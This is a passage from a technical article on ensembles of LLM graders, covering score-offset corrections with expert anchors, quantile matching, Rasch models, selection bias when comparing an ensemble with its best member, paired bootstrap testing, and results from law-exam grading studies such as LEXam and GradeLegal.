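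The study also formed every possible ensemble of three designs, each from a different model. Their average absolute offset was 37.0% smaller than the average single grader's for sentiment and 34.6% smaller for toxicity. The best single graders on both tasks already had offsets that round to 0.00, so an ensemble had almost no room to improve on them. If the ensembles average their members' scores, as the paper recommends, their absolute offset can't exceed their members' average absolute offset, so only the size of the reduction was in doubt. A smaller offset also doesn't necessarily mean smaller errors on individual sentences.

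The size of the reduction indicates how independent the graders' offsets were. Averaging three offsets would shrink the typical offset by 42% if they were independent draws from a normal distribution around zero, and not at all if the graders all erred in the same direction by the same amount. So the ten models' offsets were fairly close to independent on these tasks. When the three models had to use the same prompt and scale, the reduction was only 27.9% for sentiment and 18.6% for toxicity, presumably because a shared prompt and scale shift all the models' scores in the same direction.

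Offsets on student essays are much larger and mostly in one direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. The models' average offsets ranged from +30 points for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences can't be seen in the models' correlations with the human marks, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

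Only one of the 12 models was lenient. On four sets of English essays, all 11 models tested were harsher than the two trained human raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two humans differed from each other by about 1%. The minimum is a bad choice for such graders because its average can't be higher than the harshest grader's. Any ensemble that included Sonnet 4.6 and took the minimum would have marked the Brazilian essays at least 189 points too low on average. Al Zubaer and colleagues also warn about the harshest grader in their work on law examinations.

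A harsh grader may still be a capable model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) measured how readily each of 33 models rated social media comments as hateful. Models that scored higher on a general index of intelligence tended to be more reluctant to do so, with a correlation of 0.52. This reluctance may have little to do with strict marking, but it would be risky to drop a grader just because it gives the lowest scores.

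### Correcting the graders before combining them

The obvious remedy is to correct each grader's scores before combining them. This requires *anchors*, which are answers scored by both an expert and the grader.

The simplest correction is to subtract the grader's average offset on the anchors. A few dozen anchors are usually enough, because the error in an offset estimated from $n$ anchors multiplies the root mean squared error on new answers by only $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which is 1.05 for 10 anchors and 1.02 for 30. Sunkavalli's results follow this closely. Subtracting the offset reduced the models' average error on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining error is the graders' disagreement with the human marks on individual essays, which more anchors cannot remove.

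The practical effect can still be large. With a pass mark of 600, the harsh grader Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human marks. Subtracting its offset reduced this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

#### Correcting the range

*Standardising* corrects the range as well. If $m_x$ and $s_x$ are the average and standard deviation of the grader's scores on the anchors, and $m_y$ and $s_y$ those of the expert marks, the corrected score is

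$$x' = m_y + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x - m_x).$$

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to correct the scores of models that rated how successful a conversation was. Before correction, the distance between the distributions of model and human scores was about 0.70. Standardising with randomly chosen anchors reduced it to 0.64 with 8 anchors, 0.51 with 32 and 0.45 with 128. Matching only the lowest and highest scores increased it to between 0.95 and 1.11, probably because a single odd score can move either end of the range. The paper recommends 32 anchors.

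*Regression* is similar to standardising, but it also multiplies the stretch $s_y/s_x$ by the correlation $r$ between the grader's scores and the expert marks. This pulls uncertain scores towards the average, which minimises squared error. The mean squared error is $2(1-r)\,s_y^2$ for standardising and $(1-r^2)\,s_y^2$ for regression, or 5.2 and 4.7 for the grader with a correlation of 0.8. That grader's QWK is higher with standardising, at 0.80 compared with 0.78 for regression. Vaughn and Justice (2015) prove in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* that, in general, the linear model with the highest QWK is the least-squares model with its predictions stretched, and that its QWK equals its correlation.

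So the right correction depends on the measure of agreement. Another reason to standardise before taking the minimum is that regression gives graders with weaker correlations a narrower range, so strong students' lowest marks would tend to come from the weakest grader.

#### Matching whole distributions

Sometimes a grader's scale isn't just shifted or stretched but bent, for example if it bunches good answers together and separates bad ones. *Quantile matching* can handle this. It replaces a score with the expert mark at the same position in the distribution:

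$$x' = F_{\text{expert}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{grader}}(x)\big),$$

where $F$ is the share of anchors at or below a given score. Grader A gave the five scripts 6, 7, 11, 12 and 17, and the experts gave them 3, 6, 8, 11 and 14. A future 12 from A, its second-highest score, therefore becomes 11, the experts' second-highest mark. On the five scripts themselves A is now perfect. That is also the weakness of the method, because with five anchors it has simply memorised the marks.

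*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of correcting scores on five datasets with five-point scales. The paper's version of quantile matching ranked first overall and reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. It also brought the score distribution closer to the human one than nearly every other method did. For the methods that learn from anchors as they arrive, the result after 100 anchors was typically about 9% worse than the best result in the same run, and after 200 anchors it was 5% to 6% worse.

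On the Brazilian essays, quantile matching left an error of 178 points, compared with 160 for subtracting the offset and 154 for a linear correction. Sunkavalli attributes the worse result to overfitting, but the formulas above explain it just as well. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' average correlation with them was 0.515. Quantile matching gives the scores the same spread as the human marks, which should produce an error of $180\sqrt{2(1-0.515)} \approx 177$, while regression should produce $180\sqrt{1-0.515^2} \approx 154$. Both are within a point of the reported errors. More anchors would probably not have helped, because stretching a weakly correlated grader's scores to the experts' full range also enlarges its errors.

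Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, makes the related objection that matching distributions ignores which score belongs to which answer. This is correct, and it means that even a grader that scored at random would end up with the experts' exact distribution and look well calibrated. The paper is wrong to add that a high score could turn into a low corrected one, since quantile matching never reverses the order of two scores.

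Morandi's own experiment shows the limits of linear correction. It used an artificial grader that was 0.71 points too lenient on a five-point scale and also distorted the scale nonlinearly. GPT-4's scores stood in for expert marks. A linear correction with 100 anchors brought the offset within 0.08 points of zero. Morandi says anchors beyond the first 30 to 50 add little because a straight line can't fit a curve. A small neural network did no better with 100 anchors, but with 1,500 its average error was 0.320, compared with 0.359 for the linear correction.

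#### Many-facet Rasch models

The psychometric rating model that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* borrows is a *many-facet Rasch model*. It estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. For summaries,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$ (such as fluency), and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of getting from score $c$ to the next one. Severity changes the odds of a higher score instead of subtracting a fixed number of points. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, a 50% chance of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores falls to 27%, but a 95% chance falls only to 87%. So the effect shrinks near the ends of the scale, as it should.

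The model can compare graders with one another without expert marks, because it needs only scores for overlapping sets of answers. But it then can't show whether all the graders are too lenient, a limit it shares with the other methods that don't use expert marks. Sunkavalli avoided this by setting the human marks' severity to zero. Sachdeva and Boudol avoided it by fixing the quality of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, at the values from a model fitted only to human annotations.

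When every grader scores every answer, a Rasch model ranks the answers exactly as the mean does, because its estimate of an answer's quality depends only on the total of its scores. The model is most useful when different graders have marked different answers, since some students may have been assigned harsher graders. The basic model also has no term for a grader's score range, so it corrects for harshness but not for a habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

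#### What correction does to an ensemble

Correcting a single grader's scores without changing their order cannot improve that grader's ranking of the answers. Subasic and colleagues found the same median rank correlation, 0.494, before and after such a correction. But correcting each grader in an ensemble separately can change the ensemble's ranking, because it changes which grader supplies the median or the minimum.

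On the five scripts, removing each grader's own offset leaves C with no error and A and B each wrong by about one mark, in opposite directions. The median of the three then has no error either, while the minimum, which was the best rule before the correction, has an average error of 0.96. Anyone who corrects the graders therefore needs to choose the rule again afterwards. The correction also makes the best single grader harder to beat.

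It may also be better to use expert marks to correct the graders than to drop the worse ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that with at least 30 labelled answers, keeping and calibrating all the graders did better than dropping the less accurate ones. The exceptions were graders that were reliably worse than chance or whose output was mostly unreadable, and ensembles with no room to improve. The paper combined verdicts using statistical models that estimate each grader's reliability, so the result may not apply to a plain median.

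### When the offset won't stay put

All these corrections assume that the next batch of answers resembles the anchors. Suppose a grader is two marks too lenient on contract law and two marks too harsh on criminal law. If the anchors are split equally between the two subjects, the grader's average offset is zero, so subtracting it leaves every mark off by two. Standardising and quantile matching also fail here, because they convert a 9 the same way in both subjects.

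Subasic and colleagues had this problem with BiGGen Bench, a dataset that mixes many kinds of task and has a separate rubric for each item. Essentially none of their methods worked well on it, regardless of the model or the number of anchors. They recommend a separate correction for each task or criterion. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) similarly fits a separate non-decreasing curve for each grader on each dataset before forming its ensembles. The drawback is that every task needs its own anchors.

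A model's severity can differ even between tasks that seem alike. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models marked 9th-grade essays more harshly than the human graders did, but not 12th-grade essays, even though the rubrics were very similar. Sunkavalli had models give the same Brazilian essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. That change alone shifted their severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the model.

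Offsets can also depend on how good the answer is. On the Brazilian essays, the models were on average 62 points too generous to the weakest fifth and 216 points too harsh on the strongest. Part of this pattern arises because the essays with the highest human marks include some that a human overrated, and even a perfect grader would look harsh on those. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays, which have two human raters, by sorting the essays by one rater's marks and measuring the models against the other's. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 models were still more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where the pattern is real, subtracting one average offset leaves weak students with too many marks and strong students with too few. Standardising or regression can fix this if the pattern is roughly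 linear.

A correction can put graders on a common scale without making them accurate. Züfle and colleagues applied corrections learned from conversations between people to a new set of customer-service calls, most of them with AI agents. The distance between the models' score distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But most of the models were no better at identifying the more successful of two calls than a rule that always picked the shorter one.

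Finally, a grader can change between versions. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average mark for the same essays dropped by 133 points. In an ensemble corrected for the older version, taking the minimum would lower students' marks by most of that amount, while taking the median would change them little as long as the other graders stayed the same. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

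## How to compare an ensemble fairly with its best member

Studies estimate a grader's quality from a sample of expert-marked answers, and another sample would give a slightly different QWK or accuracy. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a grader that matches the expert on 80% of 200 answers, it is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200}$, or 2.8 percentage points. Errors of this size can easily make an ensemble appear to beat its best member when it doesn't, or hide a real improvement.

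### Picking the winner on the test answers

Suppose three graders are equally good, and the errors in their measured accuracy are independent and normally distributed. If we choose the grader with the highest measured accuracy as the best member, that measurement will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The figure of 0.85 is the same as for the minimum of three scores because the normal distribution is symmetric. On the 200 answers above, the overestimate is 2.4 points.

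*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. The excess is 0.56 standard errors for the better of two equal options, 1.03 for the best of four and 1.54 for the best of ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that some excess is expected even if the errors are not normally distributed. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate averages zero.

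Real differences between the graders reduce the excess. If the three true accuracies are one standard error apart, it falls to 0.54 standard errors, and if they are two apart, to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed a simulation error that had produced 0.22 and 0.05. Correlated measurement errors also reduce the excess. The graders all mark the same answers, so an easy sample raises all their measured accuracies together. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which lowers it from 0.85 to 0.60 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

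The comparison can be biased for or against the ensemble. If a study chooses the combining rule in advance but uses the test answers to pick the best grader, the comparison is unfair to the ensemble. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges this about its own comparison of medians with the most accurate grader. If a study chooses the best grader in advance but then reports whichever of the median and the minimum did better, it overstates the ensemble's performance by up to 0.56 standard errors. The overstatement is probably smaller in most cases, because the results of two rules applied to the same scores tend to be correlated.

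Picking the best of many ensembles makes the comparison less fair. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-grader ensembles of its five best graders. The best ensemble was right on 89.61% of problems, the best single grader on 89.55%, and the worst ensemble on 88.82%. A 0.06-point lead for the best of ten ensembles is no evidence that combining graders helped.

The largest distortions come from repeatedly adjusting something on the same few answers. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score on that set was higher than the accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Tuning a grader's prompt on a handful of marked scripts carries the same risk.

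### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

The remedy is to split the answers at random into two halves. One half is used to make every choice: the ensemble's members, its rule, any corrections to the scores, and the best single grader. The other half is used only for the comparison. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) applies this principle to the single best grader as well as the ensembles, because methods with adjustable settings can overfit a small set of labelled answers.

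The halves can then swap roles, so that every answer is used for testing. The result of a single split depends partly on chance, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used 50 splits. It tested cascades, in which a cheap grader passes the cases it is unsure about to a more expensive one. On medical chatbot replies, a cascade beat the best single grader by 2.0 points when the researchers chose its settings on the test data, but by 1.5 when they chose them on the other half.

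*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people in crisis, shows that the correction can be small even after a wide search. Its developers tried all 455 three-grader ensembles from 15 candidates and measured agreement with clinicians by Cohen's kappa, the counterpart of QWK for yes-or-no verdicts. The best ensemble scored 0.732 on the tasks used to choose it. Repeating the whole search with a fifth of the tasks held out gave 0.721. The difference was small because the ensembles had many members in common and were nearly equally good. Even the one ranked 308th scored 0.718. For the same reason, the search with held-out tasks picked the original winner only about half the time.

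Splitting means choosing with 100 answers instead of 200, which is less reliable, so the result slightly understates how well someone would do by choosing with all 200. The 50 splits also reuse the same answers, so the spread of their results is not a standard error.

### Uncertainty over answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* is the variation when the same model answers the same question again. *Data noise* is the variation that comes from which questions happened to be sampled. A study that runs its graders five times on the same scripts and reports the spread has measured only prediction noise. A school that wants to know how the graders will do on next year's students also has to account for data noise.

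Suppose an ensemble and its best member grade 100 answers. Both match the expert on 68, only the ensemble does on 12, only the best member does on 8, and neither does on 12. The ensemble leads by 80% to 76%, but the standard error of that 4-point lead is 4.5 points. If the graders are deterministic, five more runs won't show this uncertainty, because each will give the same lead.

That calculation is *paired*, because it compares the ensemble with its best member on each answer. Pairing removes the data noise that affects both equally. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate sets of students would give a standard error of 5.9 points.

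QWK has no equally simple formula for the standard error of a difference, but a *paired bootstrap* can estimate the uncertainty by imitating the drawing of new samples:

1. Make one row per answer, with the expert mark, the ensemble's score and the best member's score.
2. Draw as many rows as there are answers, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. Keep each row intact.
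3. Calculate both QWKs on the drawn rows and subtract the best member's from the ensemble's.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

If a student wrote several answers, or a grader scored several criteria per answer, the rows aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole students or whole answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* resamples whole answers. If the best member was chosen using the same answers, however, the interval will still be centred on a biased difference, because the bootstrap doesn't correct for selection.

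Testing many graders, rules or datasets requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If there were no real differences, 27 comparisons at the 5% level would still produce 1.35 significant results on average. *Holm's correction* sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/27, the next below 0.05/26 and so on, stopping at the first failure. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared a fast classification model called Jev with LLM graders, 8 of the 27 differences were significant before the correction and 4 after it.

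A difference that isn't significant may still be large. In the same paper, two graders count as at parity only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within five points of zero. Of the 19 differences that were not significant individually, 8 met this standard and 11 were inconclusive.

### Correcting the best member first

The minimum can raise QWK just by counteracting leniency. A fair comparison is therefore with the best single grader after its scores are corrected for offset and range, using a correction fitted on the half of the answers used for selection.

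The earlier example of three lenient graders shows how much this matters. Each grader scores 2 points too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. This time, we assume the graders share three quarters of their error variance.

| | QWK with original scores | QWK after removing the offset |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Median of three | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Minimum of three | 0.84 | 0.88 |

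A fair comparison removes the offset from both the single grader and the ensemble. The ensemble then leads by only about 0.01, which is the gain from combining these graders. With the original scores, the minimum seems to beat a single grader easily, but a single grader with its offset removed does better than the uncorrected minimum at a third of the cost.

### One strong grader, sampled several times

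Calling three models costs more than calling one, so an ensemble should also be compared with repeated samples from its best member at the same total cost.

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) measured how much repeated scoring alone can improve a grader's accuracy. RewardBench 2 gives a grader a query and four responses, one of them correct. The grader scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and Lail counted a success only if the correct response had the highest average score without a tie. The test covered about 1,700 examples.

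| Samples per response | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 76.8% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 79.2% | 71.4% |

Eight samples of GPT-5.4 cost 5.0 times as much as one, because the provider charges for the input once. Eight samples of mini cost 1.2 times as much as a single GPT-5.4 call, and eight samples of nano nearly matched that call at 0.4 times the price. The prices imply that an ensemble of three models as expensive as GPT-5.4 would cost more than four samples of GPT-5.4 alone. If such an ensemble beat a single GPT-5.4 call by seven points, repeated sampling of GPT-5.4 could have achieved the same gain.

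Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output nearly deterministic, eight samples still raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

These gains may not carry over to exam marking, because many of them could come from breaking ties. Lail counted every tie as an error, and using eight samples cut the number of ties from 353 to 77. In the extreme case where every tie was between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would have given 81.9% with one sample and 83.7% with eight, a gain of 1.8 points instead of 9.8. QWK has no comparable penalty for giving two students the same mark.

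Wang and colleagues' work on averaging one grader's score distribution supports this explanation, even though they gave half credit for ties. When GPT-4o scored responses without first writing out its reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of response pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0%. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the average picked the right response in 72% of those. Half credit gives 50% on tied pairs, so averaging gained 22 points on 17% of the pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained overall.

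An ensemble can also be compared with the average of a single grader's distribution, which needs only one call but requires access to the model's probabilities. The median of the distribution reached only 84.6%, and its first percentile, a rough single-grader counterpart of the minimum, reached 84.3%. Averaging also helped less when GPT-4o reasoned in writing first (from 85.1% to 87.4%), because by the end of the reasoning most of the probability was on one score. For graders that reason, repeated samples are probably the better baseline because they also vary the reasoning.

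#### What a second model adds

Lail compared mini's choices with those the full model made using eight samples. The two models chose the same response on 77.5% of examples when mini had five samples and on 78.7% when it had eight, so further samples from mini would hardly have brought them closer. An ensemble of different models can justify its extra cost only on the examples where the models still disagree.

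Lail tried to exploit them by blending the two models' scores, giving the full model more weight where mini's scores varied more. With the weighting tuned on all the examples, the blend reached 83.2%, against 81.5% for eight samples of the full model. With the weighting tuned on 80% of the examples, it reached 80.2% on the rest. Lail concludes that the first result was partly overfitting. This may be right, but the held-out set had only about 343 examples, so the 95% interval is about four points either way. The 81.5% also appears to be the full model's accuracy on all the examples, not on those 343. A paired comparison on the held-out examples would have been more informative. The experiment doesn't establish whether a second model helps or hurts.

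Equal sampling also reduced an ensemble's lead when the task was answering questions instead of grading. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models into an ensemble that beat the best of them by 2.0 points. When that model also got eight samples on the mathematics questions, the lead fell to 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 3.1. Only 120 of the 1,560 questions were mathematical, so repetition must have raised the single model's score on those by roughly five points.

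### Giving humans and ensembles the same reference

Many papers also compare an ensemble with human experts, and the result depends on how the expert mark is constructed. In *DistressBench*, the chosen ensemble had a kappa of 0.732 with individual clinicians and 0.821 with the majority verdict of three. The clinicians had a kappa of 0.640 with one another. The paper compares 0.732 with 0.640, which is fair because both figures measure agreement with individual clinicians. Comparing 0.821 with 0.640 would double the ensemble's lead, because a majority verdict contains less noise than one clinician's.

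For correlations, the size of this effect follows from a short formula. If $R$ is the correlation between two equally good experts with independent errors, and $r_1$ the grader's correlation with one of them, then its correlation with the average of $n$ experts is

$$r_n = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{R + (1-R)/n}}.$$

With the kappas from *DistressBench* in place of correlations, the formula predicts 0.84 for three clinicians, close to the observed 0.821.

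With three experts, a fair comparison leaves out one at a time and compares both that expert and the ensemble with the average of the other two. Including the expert's own mark in the average would make the expert look too good. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* leaves out a human rater's mark when it scores that rater, but it compares the graders with the average of all the raters. It therefore warns that its human figure is not an upper limit for a grader.

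How the expert average is rounded can also decide which grader comes out ahead when the results are close. On ELLIPSE, a set of English learners' essays, 46.8% of the average marks fell exactly between two levels. One model's offset was −0.46 levels when the researchers rounded these marks up, −0.23 without rounding and almost zero when they rounded down. A rule that lowers scores, such as the minimum, could therefore look accurate under one rounding convention and too harsh under another. Leaving the average unrounded avoids this problem.

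### A procedure for 200 expert-marked answers

A test on 200 answers can detect only a fairly large difference between the ensemble and its best member. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about six percentage points either way. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 1,900 answers.

1. Write down the candidate graders, the rules to try, the measure of agreement and the smallest gain that would justify the ensemble's cost.
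2. Have every grader score all 200 answers, and treat unreadable outputs as missing. From each grader that might turn out to be the best, collect as many extra samples as the ensemble's budget would buy.
3. Split the answers at random into two halves of 100, keeping each student's answers together.
4. On the first half, fit a correction for each grader's offset and range. Then choose the best grader, the ensemble's members and its rule.
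5. On the second half, score the ensemble, the corrected best member, and the corrected average of that member's repeated samples. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every answer has a held-out score from all three.
6. Do this for 50 random splits and average the differences in QWK. Note how often the same grader and the same rule win, since frequent changes mean that the candidates are nearly equal.
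7. Run the paired bootstrap on the held-out scores. For each draw of students, average the differences over the 50 splits, and apply Holm's correction if there are several comparisons.
8. Use the ensemble if its interval lies above the smallest worthwhile gain against both opponents. If either interval lies entirely below that gain, use the single grader. Otherwise, collect more expert marks or choose the cheaper option.

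## Tests of the minimum and the median on law examinations

*GradeLegal* took the idea of using the minimum score from an earlier legal benchmark, *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), in which language models answer open questions from law examinations at the University of Zurich. Three graders (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) compare each answer with the professor's reference answer and score it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark keeps the lowest of the three scores.

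To check the graders, three Swiss lawyers who co-wrote the paper scored 50 of the models' answers from 0 to 10, which took each of them about ten hours. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but an average QWK of 0.49. The gap means that the lawyers differed in severity or score range as well as in their views of individual answers.

### The alternative annotator test

Fan and colleagues didn't measure their graders by QWK. They used a test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. With three experts it works like this:

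1. Leave out one expert and average the other two experts' scores for each answer.
2. Compare the grader's distance from that average with the left-out expert's distance. The closer one wins the answer.
3. Test whether the grader wins significantly more answers than the expert.
4. Repeat this for the other two experts.

Suppose three experts score an answer 4, 6 and 8, and the grader scores it 6. Without the third expert, the average of the experts' scores is 5. The grader is one point from that average and the third expert is three points from it, so the grader wins. The grader also wins against the first expert and ties with the second.

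The *advantage probability* is the grader's share of wins, averaged over the experts. The *winning rate* is the share of experts that the grader beats significantly, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* treats 0.5 or more as enough to replace human annotators. Because experts cost more, the test also allows a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$, which is subtracted from the expert's share of wins. The grader then has to show that

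$$\rho_{\text{grader}} > \rho_{\text{expert}} - \varepsilon.$$

With a tolerance of 0.15 and enough answers, a grader can pass even if it wins slightly less than half the time.

Fan and colleagues set the tolerance to zero for their main result. Their ensemble won on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers against the three experts respectively, which gives an advantage probability of 0.713 and a winning rate of 1.00.

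The winning rate is a crude way to compare graders. With three experts it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00. On 50 answers, with the paper's correction for multiple tests, a grader needs at least 32 wins against each expert to reach 1.00, so one fewer win against one expert can lower the rate to 0.67 or less. The advantage probability is finer, but one of the paper's baselines reaches 0.507 by giving every answer 3 out of 10, regardless of its content. This works because individual experts often score far from the middle of the experts' scores, and a constant 3 is never very far from it.

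### What the minimum gained in LEXam

The table lists the results without tolerance. Every ensemble in it uses the minimum.

| Grader or ensemble | Advantage probability | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.780 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.760 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B, Phi-4 | 0.740 | 1.00 |
| **GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B** | **0.713** | **1.00** |
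| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.700 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.700 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B | 0.693 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.573 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.527 | 0.00 |

Fan and colleagues write that the minimum reaches an advantage probability of "up to 0.76", but that figure is for an ensemble with GPT-OSS-120B in place of DeepSeek-V3. The ensemble they use to grade the benchmark, which they chose for its cost, reaches 0.713.

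The minimum beat the best member of that ensemble, GPT-4o, which scored 0.660. Each of the three pairs also beat both of its members. The two ensembles with GPT-OSS-120B can't be compared this way, because the paper has no result for that model alone. But the lead over GPT-4o is 8 wins out of 150, on only 50 different answers. Fan and colleagues say that the minimum "significantly outperforms" the individual graders, but their significance tests compare graders with experts, not an ensemble with its best member.

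The ensemble also performed worse than two models outside it, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fan and colleagues preferred the ensemble because it is cheaper and because a single grader may favour answers from its own model family.

The minimum of two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, passes only with a tolerance of 0.15, although the text says that it also surpasses human graders. Without the tolerance, the minimum doesn't significantly beat any of the three experts.

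Fan and colleagues call the minimum the most effective of the strategies they tried, but they give no figures for the median or the mean. Calderon and colleagues had less success with ensembles. Across their ten datasets, adding examples to the prompt generally helped their graders, but combining graders did not bring a similar benefit.

#### Leniency in LEXam

The graders were generous, which is a good reason to expect the minimum to do well here. Fan and colleagues compared four single graders with the average expert score. The correlations in the table come from 13 English and 37 German answers.

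| Grader | Advantage probability | Offset (points out of 10) | Correlation, English | Correlation, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.780 | −0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | −0.33 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.700 | +0.69 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | +1.19 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o's correlations are about as good as DeepSeek-R1's and not far below Gemini's, but GPT-4o, unlike those two, grades more than a point too high. The advantage probability depends on distance from the experts' average, so an offset that large makes a grader lose many comparisons it would otherwise win.

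The other two members of the ensemble were probably lenient as well. Averaged over the 36 models in the paper's full results, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each gave 51.9 points out of 100, and Qwen3-32B gave 57.1. The minimum of the three scores averaged 44.6, which is 7.3 points lower than GPT-4o's average, or 0.73 on the experts' ten-point scale. If the 50 expert-scored answers were typical, taking the minimum removed about 60% of GPT-4o's leniency.

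This would also explain why Qwen3-32B was useful. On its own it had 79 wins out of 150, barely more than the 76 for a constant score of 3. Yet adding it to GPT-4o raised the advantage probability from 0.660 to 0.693. A weak grader can pull down some of the scores that a better but lenient grader set too high. Subtracting 1.19 points from GPT-4o's scores might have worked as well or better, with one grader instead of two or three, but the paper doesn't test this.

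Fan and colleagues chose the minimum for a different reason. Favouritism inflates scores, so discarding high scores should suppress it. As evidence, they point out that Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.7 points, while GPT-4o gave them 45.6 and DeepSeek-V3 44.9. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3-32B gave the highest average of the three graders to 31 of the 36 models. The gap between its score and GPT-4o's was even larger for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, which received 51.7 points from Qwen3-32B and 35.4 from GPT-4o. The median also protects against favouritism if only one of the three graders is biased towards an answer.

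These results are all for answers written by language models. When Fan and colleagues tested the graders on answers written by people, the experts found that the scores matched their own less closely. Results on student scripts, such as those in *GradeLegal*, are therefore more relevant to examinations.

### GradeLegal's scripts and ensembles

*GradeLegal* used two sets of scripts with quite different characteristics.

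| | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 71 | 16 |
| Format | Take-home | Timed mock examination |
| Average length | 6,573 words | 1,481 words |
| Average expert mark (0 to 18) | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation of the marks | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Each of the 27 models marked every script three times under each of four prompts. The bare prompt gave little more than the marking scale and the output format. The others added instructions with a rubric, with a sample solution, or with both. The study then formed two ensembles of open models:

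- The *larger* models were Mistral-Large-3 (675 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.1 (685 billion) and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.
- The *smaller* models were GPT-OSS-20B and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-30B.

For each script and run, the researchers took the minimum and the median of the three marks. They calculated QWK for each run and averaged the three values. They had doubts about the minimum but included it because others used it.

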